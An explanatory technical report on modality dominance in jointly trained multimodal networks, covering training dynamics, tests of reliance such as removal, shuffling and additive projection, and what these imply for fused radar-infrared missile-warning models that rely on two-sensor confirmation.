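# Modality dominance in jointly trained multimodal models, and what it means for radar-infrared missile warning

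## Two-sensor confirmation and jointly trained networks

A multimodal neural network learns from examples to turn two or more kinds of input, or modalities, such as sound and video, into one output. Networks that learn from all their inputs at once often end up depending mostly on one modality, although another also carries useful information. This is called modality dominance. In most applications it reduces accuracy somewhat. The consequences could be worse in missile warning, where the United States uses both infrared satellites and ground radars so that a fault in one type of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. If a single network combined both data streams into one verdict, that verdict might depend on one sensor type while appearing to be confirmed by two. There is no known public test of a radar-infrared warning model for modality dominance, so the evidence comes from other networks,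 and applying it to missile warning is an inference.

### Why missile warning uses two kinds of sensor

Requiring two kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology, where a phenomenology is the physical effect that a sensor detects. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, define it as the principle that at least two different types of sensor or detection method must confirm a nuclear attack before any response. Their example is satellite detection plus radar confirmation. They describe the US system as applying the requirement earlier, issuing an alert only when two different and independent sensor systems have detected the potential threat.

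The two sensor types observe a missile at different points in its flight. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff, during the boost phase. In mid-course, ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland track the missile itself and reinforce the satellite data. The Space Force is developing new infrared satellites to replace the present ones, but they will not change this division of labour or the time available for warning. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, and waiting for the radars uses up part of that time.

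Waiting for a second sensor type to confirm an alarm protects against a fault that affects only one type. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts the best-known example. On the night of September 26, 1983, the satellite part of the Soviet early-warning system reported several missiles launched from the United States. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm it. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. Such lighting has no obvious way to produce a radar echo, so a radar check would very probably have found no missiles.

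Radars have also raised false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its combat computer in training mode during an official visit, without telling the higher command. The radar node reported a missile attack from China, and the army command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Satellites would have detected no missile plume. Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 is somewhat exaggerated, because Soviet procedure did not call for a launch on an alarm alone, but both incidents show the kind of error that a second type of sensor is meant to catch.

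Two-sensor confirmation does not prevent every false alarm. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, most likely because Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar's operators. The rocket was real and hot, so an infrared sensor with a view of it could have confirmed the radar's detection. Agreement between sensors is evidence that something is flying, but much weaker evidence of what it is or why it was launched.

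Pairs other than radar and infrared are also possible. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes infrared and nuclear-detonation sensors as two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. This independence is important, and US procedure has, at least in the past, kept radar and infrared separate on paper. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction that bases its rating of warning coverage on separate infrared and radar ratings.

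### How a network learns from two inputs

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are called weights. In a network with two modalities, each modality usually has its own stack of layers, called an encoder, which converts raw data into features. Features are numbers that summarise whatever in the data helps with the task. At some point the network combines the two streams, which is called fusion.

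*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) groups networks by the depth at which they combine modalities. Early fusion combines the raw inputs, so there are effectively no separate encoders. Intermediate fusion combines partly processed features, and late fusion combines the streams close to the output.

Later arguments depend on two network designs. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a late-fusion network that passes each modality through a one-layer encoder, adds the two sets of features together, and uses a simple classifier to turn the sum into a score for each possible answer. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) studies an intermediate-fusion network with one branch per modality. At several depths, a connecting module summarises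 both branches and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken features in each. Each branch then makes its own prediction, and the network outputs the average.

In the late-fusion network of Huang and colleagues, the classifier receives the sum of the two encoders' contributions, so a large contribution from one can make up for a small one from the other. The network does not compare separate verdicts from two sensors, as a reader familiar with missile warning might expect from the term "late fusion".

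Training starts from random weights. The network processes examples whose correct answers are known, and a formula, the loss, measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. For a weight w the rule is

w(new) = w(old) − η × (rate at which the loss changes with w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In joint training, all parts of the network follow this rule at once, against one shared loss. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) splits the update of each encoder into two factors: how much the loss would change if that encoder's features changed, and how much the features would change if its weights did. The first factor depends on the whole network. If one modality has already brought the loss close to zero, there is little error left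 for the other encoder to learn from, however good its data.

A toy calculation shows that joint training can give one sensor much more influence than the other even when both are perfectly reliable. Suppose that an infrared reading is always 2 and a radar reading always 1 during an attack, and that both are 0 otherwise. The model's output is a × infrared + b × radar. The correct output is 2 for an attack and 0 for no attack, the loss is half the squared difference, both weights start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Each weight moves in proportion to its own reading, so the first attack example raises a by 0.4 and b by 0.2, which brings the output to 1.0. Each later attack example raises the weights by half as much as the one before, and they settle at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. In an attack, infrared then contributes 1.6 to the output and radar 0.4, a fourfold difference that arises only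 because the infrared readings are larger numbers.

### Dominance, imbalance and the other names

Modality imbalance means that a model learns unequally from its modalities or uses them unequally, and dominance is its strong form. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes imbalance in classification models as a category of failure modes in which one modality outperforms the others under joint training. *MOSAIC* (2026) stresses a practical symptom, that a jointly trained network can do worse than the best network trained on a single modality. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (2025) stresses another, that a model can work well with every input present but degrade badly when one is missing.

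These descriptions mix up a poorly trained encoder with a finished model whose decisions lean on one modality, though either can occur without the other. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the two and faults existing remedies for dealing only with the encoders, which leaves the finished model's dependence on one modality uncorrected. That dependence is the more direct concern for a warning system, because an excellent radar encoder is no help if the later layers give its features almost no weight.

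The rival names mostly reflect different views of the cause. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* ties "unimodal bias" to timing, since the network learns from different modalities at different times during joint training. Wu and colleagues call a training process "greedy" when it produces models that rely on only one of the available modalities, and they hypothesize that this is the modality the network learns from fastest. Huang and colleagues prefer "modality competition" and emphasize luck. In their analysis, only the modalities that happen to correlate better with the random starting weights of their encoders win.

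The term "modality laziness" comes from Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. It describes a result more than a cause: jointly trained encoders are worse than encoders of the same design trained alone. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces modality collapse to the fusion part of the network, where single neurons end up encoding features from more than one modality and the features interfere.

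If learning speed determines which sensor dominates, the one with the easier signal should dominate every time engineers train the model. But if dominance depends on the starting weights, retraining the same model on the same data could change which sensor dominates. Some networks could fit the first explanation and others the second.

### Three situations that look alike

A network that leans on one modality is not necessarily doing anything wrong. Three quite different situations can produce the same lopsided measurement.

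Sometimes one modality is more informative than the other. For example, a network that identifies birds from a clear recording and a blurred photograph should rely on the recording.

In other cases both modalities carry useful information of their own, but the network learned one first and never fully learned the other. Wu and colleagues address this case, since they assume that both modalities help predict the answer. Better training might recover the accuracy lost this way. The network may not learn the more useful modality first. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* proves this for simplified networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps of ordinary ones. With late fusion, these networks learn first from the modality that correlates more strongly with the correct output, even where the other contributes more to it.

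Alternatively, the modalities may be redundant, so that either would be enough. The same analysis shows that in the extreme case, where one input is a rescaled copy of the other, a late-fusion network never learns the second input. The toy model above did give radar some weight, but it had no encoders, and with encoders the first modality's head start matters more. Failing to learn the second input is not an error by the usual standards of machine learning, because that input could not have improved any answer.

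A measured imbalance does not always show whether a model is neglecting useful information or one modality is enough by itself. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) trains small classifiers on each encoder's features and measures imbalance as the gap in their accuracy. The gap was 0.268 on CREMA-D, a collection of clips for recognising emotion from sound and video, and 0.178 on CH-SIMS, a sentiment dataset that includes text, though the CH-SIMS result varied widely between training runs. The paper counts both as high imbalance. It attributes the first to dominance by audio and the second to text being sufficient, since models given only text come within roughly one percentage point of models given every modality. The CH-SIMS gap is therefore weak evidence of wasted information.

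Training a network on each modality alone helps to tell the cases apart. If the neglected modality does badly alone, it probably carried little useful information, although it may still help in combination. If it does well alone, the joint network left useful information unused if a better-trained combination beats either modality alone, and the two modalities are redundant for that task if no combination improves on the other modality.

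When two modalities carry the same information, an ordinary classifier loses nothing by ignoring one, but a missile warning model loses the ability to confirm an attack. In a real attack, the plume and the radar track are supposed to point to the same conclusion, and confirmation depends on that overlap. Because the two sensors are redundant, a model could score perfectly on its test data while ignoring the second one.

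Some tasks require a network to use both inputs. Du and colleagues give the example of answering questions about pictures, where the same image can call for totally different answers depending on the question. They use "paired features" for those a network can learn only from the interaction of two modalities, and "uni-modal features" for those it would also learn from one modality alone. *MSCR* (2026) also addresses whether predictive information is available from individual modalities or requires observing them jointly. In most training examples, predicting "attack" or "no attack" is unlikely to require both sensors. Where one clear signal is enough to get the label right, the network can reach a low loss without learning to use the other.

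### Receiving, responding and requiring

Suppose a fused warning model computes a score from radar and infrared data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The model receives both inputs if both enter the calculation, and it responds to both if a change in either can change the score. It requires both sensors to indicate an attack only if neither sensor's data, however alarming, can push the score past the threshold while the other sensor's data indicate no attack. A model can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third.

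The toy model does this. If its alarm threshold is 1.5, an attack reading from infrared sets off the alarm even with radar at zero, because the score is 1.6. Radar alone gives a score of 0.4, which is too low to set it off. An engineer who checked whether the model "uses" radar would find that it does, since the radar reading changes the score every time.

If the weights are instead a = 0.5 and b = 1, each sensor contributes 1 in an attack. The score is still 2, but neither sensor can reach 1.5 by itself, so this second version requires both. Both versions have zero loss on every example in which the sensors agree, so further training on such examples would not move the model from the first version to the second. The two versions would have different losses on examples in which one sensor reports an attack, the other does not, and the correct answer is "no attack". A real training set may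 or may not contain enough of these examples.

The alternative is a both-required rule, which judges each sensor type separately and raises an alarm only if each indicates an attack. An alarm under this rule guarantees that both sensor types indicated an attack, which even a very high fused score does not. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese early warning, Richter and Tom (2026) write that dual phenomenology depends on being able to identify the source of the data, and that fused verdicts can erode the ability to trace a detection back to a distinct type of sensor. They add that operators short of time may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of waiting for two physically distinct systems to agree.

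## Accuracy and reliance tests on finished networks

The simplest test of a jointly trained network compares its accuracy with that of networks trained on each modality alone. In an early comparison, *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2020) found that joint networks often do worse than the best single-modality network, even though they receive more information and could give an unhelpful modality no weight.

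The main dataset was Kinetics, about 260,000 video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. The networks received up to three modalities: colour video frames, audio, and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. The joint networks used late fusion, and all four combinations of modalities were less accurate than the best single-modality network. The figures below are the share of held-out clips each network labelled correctly.

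| Inputs | Joint network | Best single-modality network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and audio | 71.4% | 72.6% (video) | −1.2 |
| Video and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (video) | −1.3 |
| Audio and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) | −3.8 |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (video) | −2.6 |

Wang and colleagues propose two causes. Joint networks have more weights, so they overfit more, learning patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. Modalities also overfit at different rates, so a single training schedule cannot suit them all.

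Accuracy on the training clips supports both explanations. The three-modality network labelled 96.5% of them correctly, against 90.0% for video alone, yet it did worse on held-out clips. The audio network reached 85.9% on the training clips and only 19.7% on held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised them. Common defences against overfitting hardly helped. The best was dropout, which randomly switches off features during training and brought video plus audio to 72.9% on held-out clips, only 0.3 points above video alone.

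### The overfitting ratio and Gradient-Blending

To compare modalities, Wang and colleagues measure how much of what a network learns carries over to new examples. Between two points in training, they record how far the loss on held-out examples falls, which they call generalization (G). They also record how much the gap between held-out loss and training loss widens, which is overfitting (O). The overfitting-to-generalization ratio is

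OGR = (increase in the gap) ÷ (fall in held-out loss).

Suppose a video network and an audio network both start with a training loss of 2.0 and a held-out loss of 2.1, and both bring the training loss down to 1.2. The video network's held-out loss falls to 1.6, so the gap between its two losses widens from 0.1 to 0.4, and its ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The audio network's held-out loss falls only to 2.0, so its gap widens from 0.1 to 0.8, and its ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7. Judging by training loss alone, the two networks would seem to be learning equally well.

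Gradient-Blending, the remedy in the same paper, adds a separate classifier to each encoder and keeps the one on the combined features. Training reduces a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses, with each weight proportional to G ÷ O². In the example, video gets 0.5 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 5.6 and audio gets 0.1 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.2, so the video loss counts about 27 times as much. These weights minimize the expected squared ratio for a single training step if the modalities' overfitting is uncorrelated. The formula resembles the standard way of averaging measurements, in which noisier ones count for less.

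Gradient-Blending raised the accuracy of video plus audio on Kinetics to 74.7% with weights calculated once at the start, and to 75.8% with weights recalculated every few passes through the data. Video alone reached 72.6%, so audio did carry useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to use.

The method is not designed to make the modalities equal, however. On Kinetics it weighted the video loss at 0.63, the combined loss at 0.36 and the audio loss at 0.01. A network trained this way can be more accurate and still depend mainly on video.

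Joint training does not always reduce accuracy. On a reduced version of AudioSet, a collection of clips labelled by the sounds in them, an ordinary joint network scored 36.5 on a 100-point precision measure, compared with 29.1 for audio alone and 22.1 for video alone. Gradient-Blending raised the score only slightly, to 37.8, because the weights it calculated were close to equal.

### What accuracy leaves open

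When a joint network is less accurate than a single-modality network, training has missed a better solution that was available. That comparison doesn't show which modality the joint network depends on, but results for individual actions, which an overall accuracy figure hides, sometimes give a hint. On clips of people laughing, Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary video-and-audio network was more accurate than the video-only network but less accurate than the audio-only one, so it probably underused the sound.

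High accuracy can be just as misleading, as research showed on visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, recount how a method that ignored the picture "broke" an early challenge by scoring highly, because many answers could be guessed from the questions alone. For example, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, note that the usual answer to a "how many" question was "2".

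Researchers responded by rebalancing the data. One result was VQA 2.0, whose annotations were meant to make the picture necessary. Text-only models still answered 44.3% of its questions correctly, according to figures that Hessel and Lee cite, compared with about 23% for always giving the most common answer.

SocialIQ, a later dataset in which models judge whether a statement about a social situation in a video is true, had a similar flaw. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on the statements alone, without the videos or the questions, and it reached 68.65% accuracy. The dataset's original baseline, which used every input, scored 64.84%. True statements tended to be positive in tone and false ones negative, so an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7% without any training on the task.

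A joint network can also beat every single-modality network while relying mostly on one input. Suppose that a video network labels 80 of 100 clips correctly and an audio network labels 60. A joint network copies the video network's answer on 94 clips and uses the sound only on the other six, where the picture is too dark. If this corrects five of the video network's mistakes, the joint network scores 85 and beats both, even though sound had no influence on 94 of its 100 answers. A tester has to change the inputs and observe the outputs to detect this.

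### Removing and shuffling a modality

The most direct test of reliance is to remove one modality from a finished network's input and measure the loss of accuracy. A network usually expects a full set of inputs, so the tester replaces the missing modality with zeros or its average value. The conditional utilization rate of Wu and colleagues is a measure of this kind, but it removes information passing between the branches of a network instead of at the input.

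Shuffling keeps the inputs realistic one modality at a time. For each test example, the tester keeps one modality and takes the other from a randomly chosen example. Gat and colleagues define the perceptual score of a modality as

accuracy with the true inputs − average accuracy with that modality shuffled.

A score near zero means that the network does about as well with somebody else's data as with the right data.

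The toy warning model from the previous section, with its alarm threshold of 1.5, shows how these tests work and where they fail. Half of the test examples are attacks, where both sensors give an attack reading. In the other half, both read zero. We compare three versions of the model that differ in how much each sensor contributes in an attack. In the first, infrared contributes 1.6 and radar 0.4, so infrared alone is enough to trigger an alarm. In the second, each contributes 1.0, so an alarm requires both. In the third, each contributes 1.6, so either is enough. All three versions are 100% accurate on the test set. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy each version loses under each test.

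| Version | Radar set to zero | Infrared set to zero | Radar shuffled | Infrared shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared decides | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Both required | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Both tests expose the version in which infrared decides, since only infrared can pass the threshold by itself.

Removal tests fail on the version in which either sensor is enough. Removing one sensor doesn't lower accuracy because the model can still use the other, so a tester might conclude that the model uses neither. Removal tests usually have this weakness when inputs are redundant. Testers can partly overcome it by removing modalities in every combination, since removing both here would lower accuracy by 50 points.

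Shuffling shows that the either-is-enough version responds to both sensors, but it gives that version the same scores as the one that requires both, even though the two make opposite errors. The version that requires both misses an attack when an attack example receives a quiet radar reading. The either-is-enough version raises a false alarm when a quiet example receives an attack reading from radar. A single accuracy figure counts these errors alike, so a test of a warning model would have to count missed attacks and false alarms separately.

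The choice of replacement value matters too. In this example, a radar reading of zero means "no attack", so zero is not neutral. The radar never returns the average reading, 0.5, so a network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network treats real readings.

Shuffling also understates a model's reliance on radar when attacks are rare. If one test example in a hundred is an attack, shuffling radar in the version that requires both sensors lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, because most quiet examples receive another quiet reading. To adjust for easy tasks, Gat and colleagues divide this drop by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. That gap is also one point here, so the adjusted score is about 99%. They also suggest dividing the drop by the model's own accuracy when comparing stronger and weaker models on the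 same task.

### What shuffling found

On VQA 2.0, Gat and colleagues found that models used the pictures but usually relied more on the questions. LXMERT, a network pretrained on large collections of pictures with text, answered 69.0% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled pictures and to 27.4% with shuffled questions. Reliance on the pictures depended on the kind of question. Shuffling the pictures lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 21 points on yes/no questions and by 44 points on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

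VQA-CP rearranges the same data so that the common answers differ between training and testing, in order to penalise models that guess from the wording of the question. The most accurate model tested, CSS, answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with their original pictures and 82.5% with pictures from unrelated examples.

CSS creates extra training examples by masking parts of pictures or questions and changing the answers. It improved scores on a benchmark designed to make models use the pictures, but mostly by changing which answers the model favored. For questions beginning with "has", the correct answer was always "no" in the original training data and always "yes" in the test data. The extra examples made the training split even, and the model trained with CSS then answered "yes" every time. When the researchers trained an older model on unaltered pictures and questions with the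 same answer proportions, its overall accuracy came within about 0.4 points of that of CSS.

Gat and colleagues conclude more broadly that newer, more accurate models tend to use visual data less than their predecessors. Their results on VQA 2.0 do not fit that trend, because LXMERT, the most accurate of the four models tested there, also lost the most accuracy when the pictures were shuffled. The evidence for a general decline is therefore weaker than the evidence about CSS.

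In a task where models discuss a picture over several rounds, shuffling the picture's caption barely changed the scores of any model tested. Gat and colleagues suggest that the captions were redundant, but uninformative captions would give the same result. In another task, models counted people in a crowd from an image and a sound recording. Shuffling the sound lowered the score by 3.8 points when the images were sharp. The drop was larger with degraded images, either 5.9 or 9.9 points (the published figures disagree). A model's reliance on one modality can thus depend on the quality of the other, so a test under good conditions may not predict reliance under bad ones.

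*SHAPE* (2022) criticises the perceptual score because shuffling changes the data by combining modalities that don't belong together. The score therefore partly measures how strongly the modalities are correlated. Replacing a modality with one from an example with the same correct answer can also have the opposite effect to using one from an example with a different answer, and the two effects can cancel out in the average. *SHAPE* proposes reporting the two cases separately.

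Shuffling tests a network on combinations of readings that never occur, which is a drawback in most applications but partly an advantage for missile warning. Two-sensor confirmation exists to catch cases where one sensor's reading indicates an attack and the other's is quiet, and shuffling produces such cases. Shuffled data are still only a rough substitute for a real fault, because the misleading reading comes from a genuine attack rather than from something like odd lighting.

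### Removing interactions between modalities

Hessel and Lee designed a test of whether a network's accuracy depends on combining its inputs, or whether adding together separate scores for each input would be as accurate. Their method, the empirical multimodally-additive projection, replaces the network's outputs with the closest ones that such a sum could produce.

Take a warning model that multiplies its readings, so that the score is infrared × radar and an alarm requires more than 1. The test set has one attack, with readings of 2 and 1, and one quiet example, with two zeros. The method has four steps:

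1. Run the model on every pairing of an infrared reading with a radar reading, including mismatched ones. The attack pair scores 2 and the other three pairings score 0.
2. For each infrared reading, average the scores over all radar readings. This gives 1 for the attack reading and 0 for the quiet one. Doing the same for each radar reading also gives 1 and 0.
3. Average all four scores, which gives 0.5.
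4. For each real example, add its infrared average to its radar average and subtract the overall average. The attack gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the quiet example gets 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The model's decisions are the same after the projection as before it, so the interaction made no difference to accuracy. If accuracy had dropped sharply after the projection, that would have meant the model depended on the interaction.

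The test passes basic checks. Hessel and Lee built an artificial task that no sum of separate scores for each modality can solve. The projection cut a neural network's accuracy on this task from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, it cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%, slightly below the text-only models. So LXMERT had learned to combine pictures with questions, which the dataset was built to require.

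The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the sentiment or purpose of social media posts from their text and images. On six of them, the projection barely lowered the best joint model's score. In one sentiment task, text alone scored 73.1%, images alone 67.2% and the best joint model 80.9%, which fell only to 80.7% after the projection. The joint model's gain of nearly eight points over text alone came almost entirely from adding up evidence from the two sources, with very little from interactions between them.

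This does not mean that those models relied on one modality. The two inputs to a sum can have equal influence, or one can have almost none, and the projection does not distinguish between these cases. It would leave all three versions of the additive warning model above unchanged.

An unchanged score also doesn't rule out a model that requires both sensors. Hessel and Lee point out that, with one yes/no feature per modality, a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible logical rules, including "both". The two exceptions depend on whether the features match. Hessel and Lee also tried more than five million randomly generated rules with three features per modality, and a sum reproduced none of them perfectly. A rule such as "infrared and radar agree on the missile's path" might well need a true interaction, and the projection could help show whether a model had learned it.

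### MissBench and missing data

*MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies removal tests more systematically, to models that recognise emotion or sentiment from language, video and sound. It compares conditions in which each modality is missing equally often with conditions in which one is missing much more often than the others, and it introduces two indices.

The Modality Equity Index is meant to measure how evenly a finished model depends on its modalities. For each modality, testers run the model on every combination of inputs that excludes that modality, replacing the missing inputs with zeros, and record each drop in performance. They divide each modality's average drop by the spread of its drops and convert the results into shares. A formula based on entropy, a measure of how evenly shares are distributed, then combines the shares into a single number.

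Oddly, the design can give a larger share to a modality whose removal causes a smaller but steadier loss. If leaving out one modality lowers performance by 10, 11 or 12 points, depending on what else is missing, and leaving out another lowers it by 20, 40 or 60, the first modality's share is more than five times as large as the second's.

The index is also hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues describe 1 as perfect balance and 0 as dominance by one modality, but their printed formula gives the reverse. In their discussion, they treat high values as a sign of balance in some places and of dominance in others. Values were mostly below 25% on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, and typically 70–90% on CMU-MOSI, a set of video reviews. The models therefore seem to have divided their reliance differently on the two datasets, but it is unclear which dataset produced the more lopsided models.

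The Modality Learning Index describes training rather than the finished model. At each step, it measures the size of the weight changes associated with each modality, then how much the modalities differ in their step-to-step variation. Higher values mean less coordinated learning. On IEMOCAP, the index for a method called RedCore rose from 35% to 43% as missing rates increased equally across modalities, and from 41% to 56% with unequal rates. The same four results, with identical margins of variation, also appear for another method on CMU-MOSI, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

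The plain accuracy figures are more informative than either index. On CMU-MOSI, Pham and colleagues tested six training methods with an average of 30% of the data missing. Every method was less accurate when language was the modality missing most often. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 64.3% when language was missing 60% of the time, and from 70.7% to 74.8% when video or sound was instead.

All six models depended heavily on language, though this may be because language is the best guide to sentiment. The models had also trained with the same pattern of missing data, so the comparison reflects what they could learn as well as what they relied on.

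### Text and images in vision-language models

The most varied recent measurements come from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Many of them attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, so a preference for text could come from that earlier training rather than from joint training. The 2025 studies also tested models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so their results are better evidence of what can happen than of how the best models of late 2026 behave.

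*Words or Vision* (2025) gave models an image, a question and a piece of text that sometimes contradicted the image. Models tended to follow the text, which the paper calls "blind faith in text". Openly available models usually did so in more than half of the cases, and proprietary models less often. Some models barely distinguished correct text from incorrect text. Qwen2-VL-7B preferred the text more strongly when it was wrong (29%) than when it was right (13%).

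Models can also favor the image over the text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired images with contradictory captions and asked models to report one or the other. LLaVA-1.5 was often misled by the caption when asked about the image, at least on some datasets. But InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were often misled by the image when asked about the caption. Asking only about images would not have revealed this bias toward the image. The direction of the bias varied with the model and the dataset.

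Some researchers measure a model's attention instead of changing its inputs. Attention is the set of numbers that determines how much each piece of the input contributes at each stage of processing. *When Language Overrules* (2025) ranked test questions by how strongly the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text over the image. For the 20% of questions where attention most favoured text, removing the images cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. The paper takes this as a sign that attention is misdirected, since the model attends least to images on the questions where they matter most.

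The same result gives reason for caution about using attention to measure reliance. The model lost two-thirds of its correct answers without the images, so it was evidently using them even though they received little attention. Attention in a fused warning model would therefore be weak evidence of which sensor determined its output.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting findings. It treats a model's answer as a combination of the model's prior expectations, the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image, with two adjustable numbers to allow for bias in how the model combines them. This simple description accurately predicted which modality models would follow under new combinations of degraded text and images, and also under kinds of degradation that the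 researchers had not used to set the two numbers.

The approach separates the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. Suppose the text supports one answer with a strength of 3, the image supports another with a strength of 1, and the model multiplies text evidence by 1 and image evidence by 1.5. The text's answer then scores 3 and the image's scores 1.5, so the model follows the text even though it gives image evidence more weight. Barua and colleagues found that real models can behave this way, which would explain why some studies reported dominance by text and others by vision.

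A fused warning model could likewise follow the infrared data because they were clearer in the test, or because it gives radar data little weight however clear they are. Testers could not distinguish these causes using one fixed level of signal quality. They would have to weaken each sensor's signal separately, in steps, and record the point at which the model's decision changed.

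## Mathematical analyses of joint training

Tests of a trained network can show that it depends on one modality, but not how training caused this. To study the cause, researchers have solved the training equations for networks much simpler than those used in practice. Most of their explanations start from an error signal shared by both encoders, but they differ on which modality the network learns faster and whether the other ever catches up.

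### One error signal for two encoders

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, analyse a classifier with separate encoders for sound and video. It joins their features and applies one final layer of weights, so the score for each possible answer is a sum:

score = (sound weights × sound features) + (video weights × video features) + constant.

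The network converts the scores into probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The rate at which this loss changes with a score is simply the predicted probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. Call this rate the error. For each training example, gradient descent changes the sound weights by

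−η × error × sound features,

and the change to the sound encoder contains the same error as a factor. Nothing else in the sound branch's update depends on the video branch. The two branches therefore influence each other only through the error, which depends on the sum of their contributions.

A warning model that chooses between "attack" and "no attack" needs only one score. It calculates the probability of an attack as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), and on a real attack its error is that probability minus 1. Suppose the infrared branch already contributes 4 to the score and the untrained radar branch contributes 0. The probability is then 0.982 and the error is −0.018. A radar network trained alone would start with a score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5 and an error of −0.5. This example therefore corrects the radar encoder about 28 times more weakly in joint training than in training on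 radar alone, however good the radar data are.

The sum can also hide mistakes. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* that the better modality can "correct" the other's errors in the total. If radar contributes −1 on that attack, which is evidence for the wrong answer, and infrared contributes 5, the score is still 4 and the error is still −0.018. Alone, the radar network would have an error of −0.73, which would push it strongly in the right direction.

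Both papers report a pattern that fits this analysis. On VGGSound, a collection of video clips chosen for their sounds, a joint network outperformed both single-modality networks, but each of its encoders performed worse than the same encoder trained alone, and the gap was larger for the video encoder.

The argument also applies to features within a single modality. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a network's failure to learn rare features once frequent ones have reduced the error. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small example in which a network with 500 hidden units sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough to separate the classes, the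 network uses only that coordinate.

One modality is completely neglected only if the other is enough by itself. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the effect for a network that combines text and images. When the text has the clearer signal, the text branch drives the error towards zero, and the image encoder stops learning even if its features are still poor. This assumes that text alone can fit the answers. Wherever the leading modality gives a wrong or uncertain answer, the error stays large and the other encoder keeps learning. The shared-error argument therefore implies severe neglect when the modalities are redundant, and only partial neglect when each resolves cases the other cannot. It does not by itself determine how long the neglect lasts.

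### Why late fusion delays the second modality

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* calculates the delay for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In the smallest version, each modality is a single number and each branch has one encoder weight and one final weight. A late-fusion network then computes

output = a₂ × a₁ × A + b₂ × b₁ × B,

where A and B are the two inputs. All four weights start close to zero.

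A change in b₁ affects the output only through b₂, so the update to b₁ is proportional to b₂, and likewise the update to b₂ is proportional to b₁. While both are tiny, their updates are tiny too, so they grow exponentially, slowly at first and then rapidly. Their growth rate is the covariance between the modality and the correct output, meaning the average product of the two when each averages zero. The rapid growth starts first in the modality with the larger covariance, ignoring sign.

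Once the network has learned A, it enters the unimodal phase, in which learning stalls. The remaining error may still be related to B, but b₁ and b₂ are both nearly zero, so their updates are too. The network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some directions.

In an early-fusion network the inputs share the final weight:

output = v × (a × A + b × B).

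Learning A makes v large, and the update to b is proportional to v, so b immediately starts growing faster. The network has no stationary point at which it has learned A but not B. Early-fusion linear networks therefore learn both modalities almost simultaneously.

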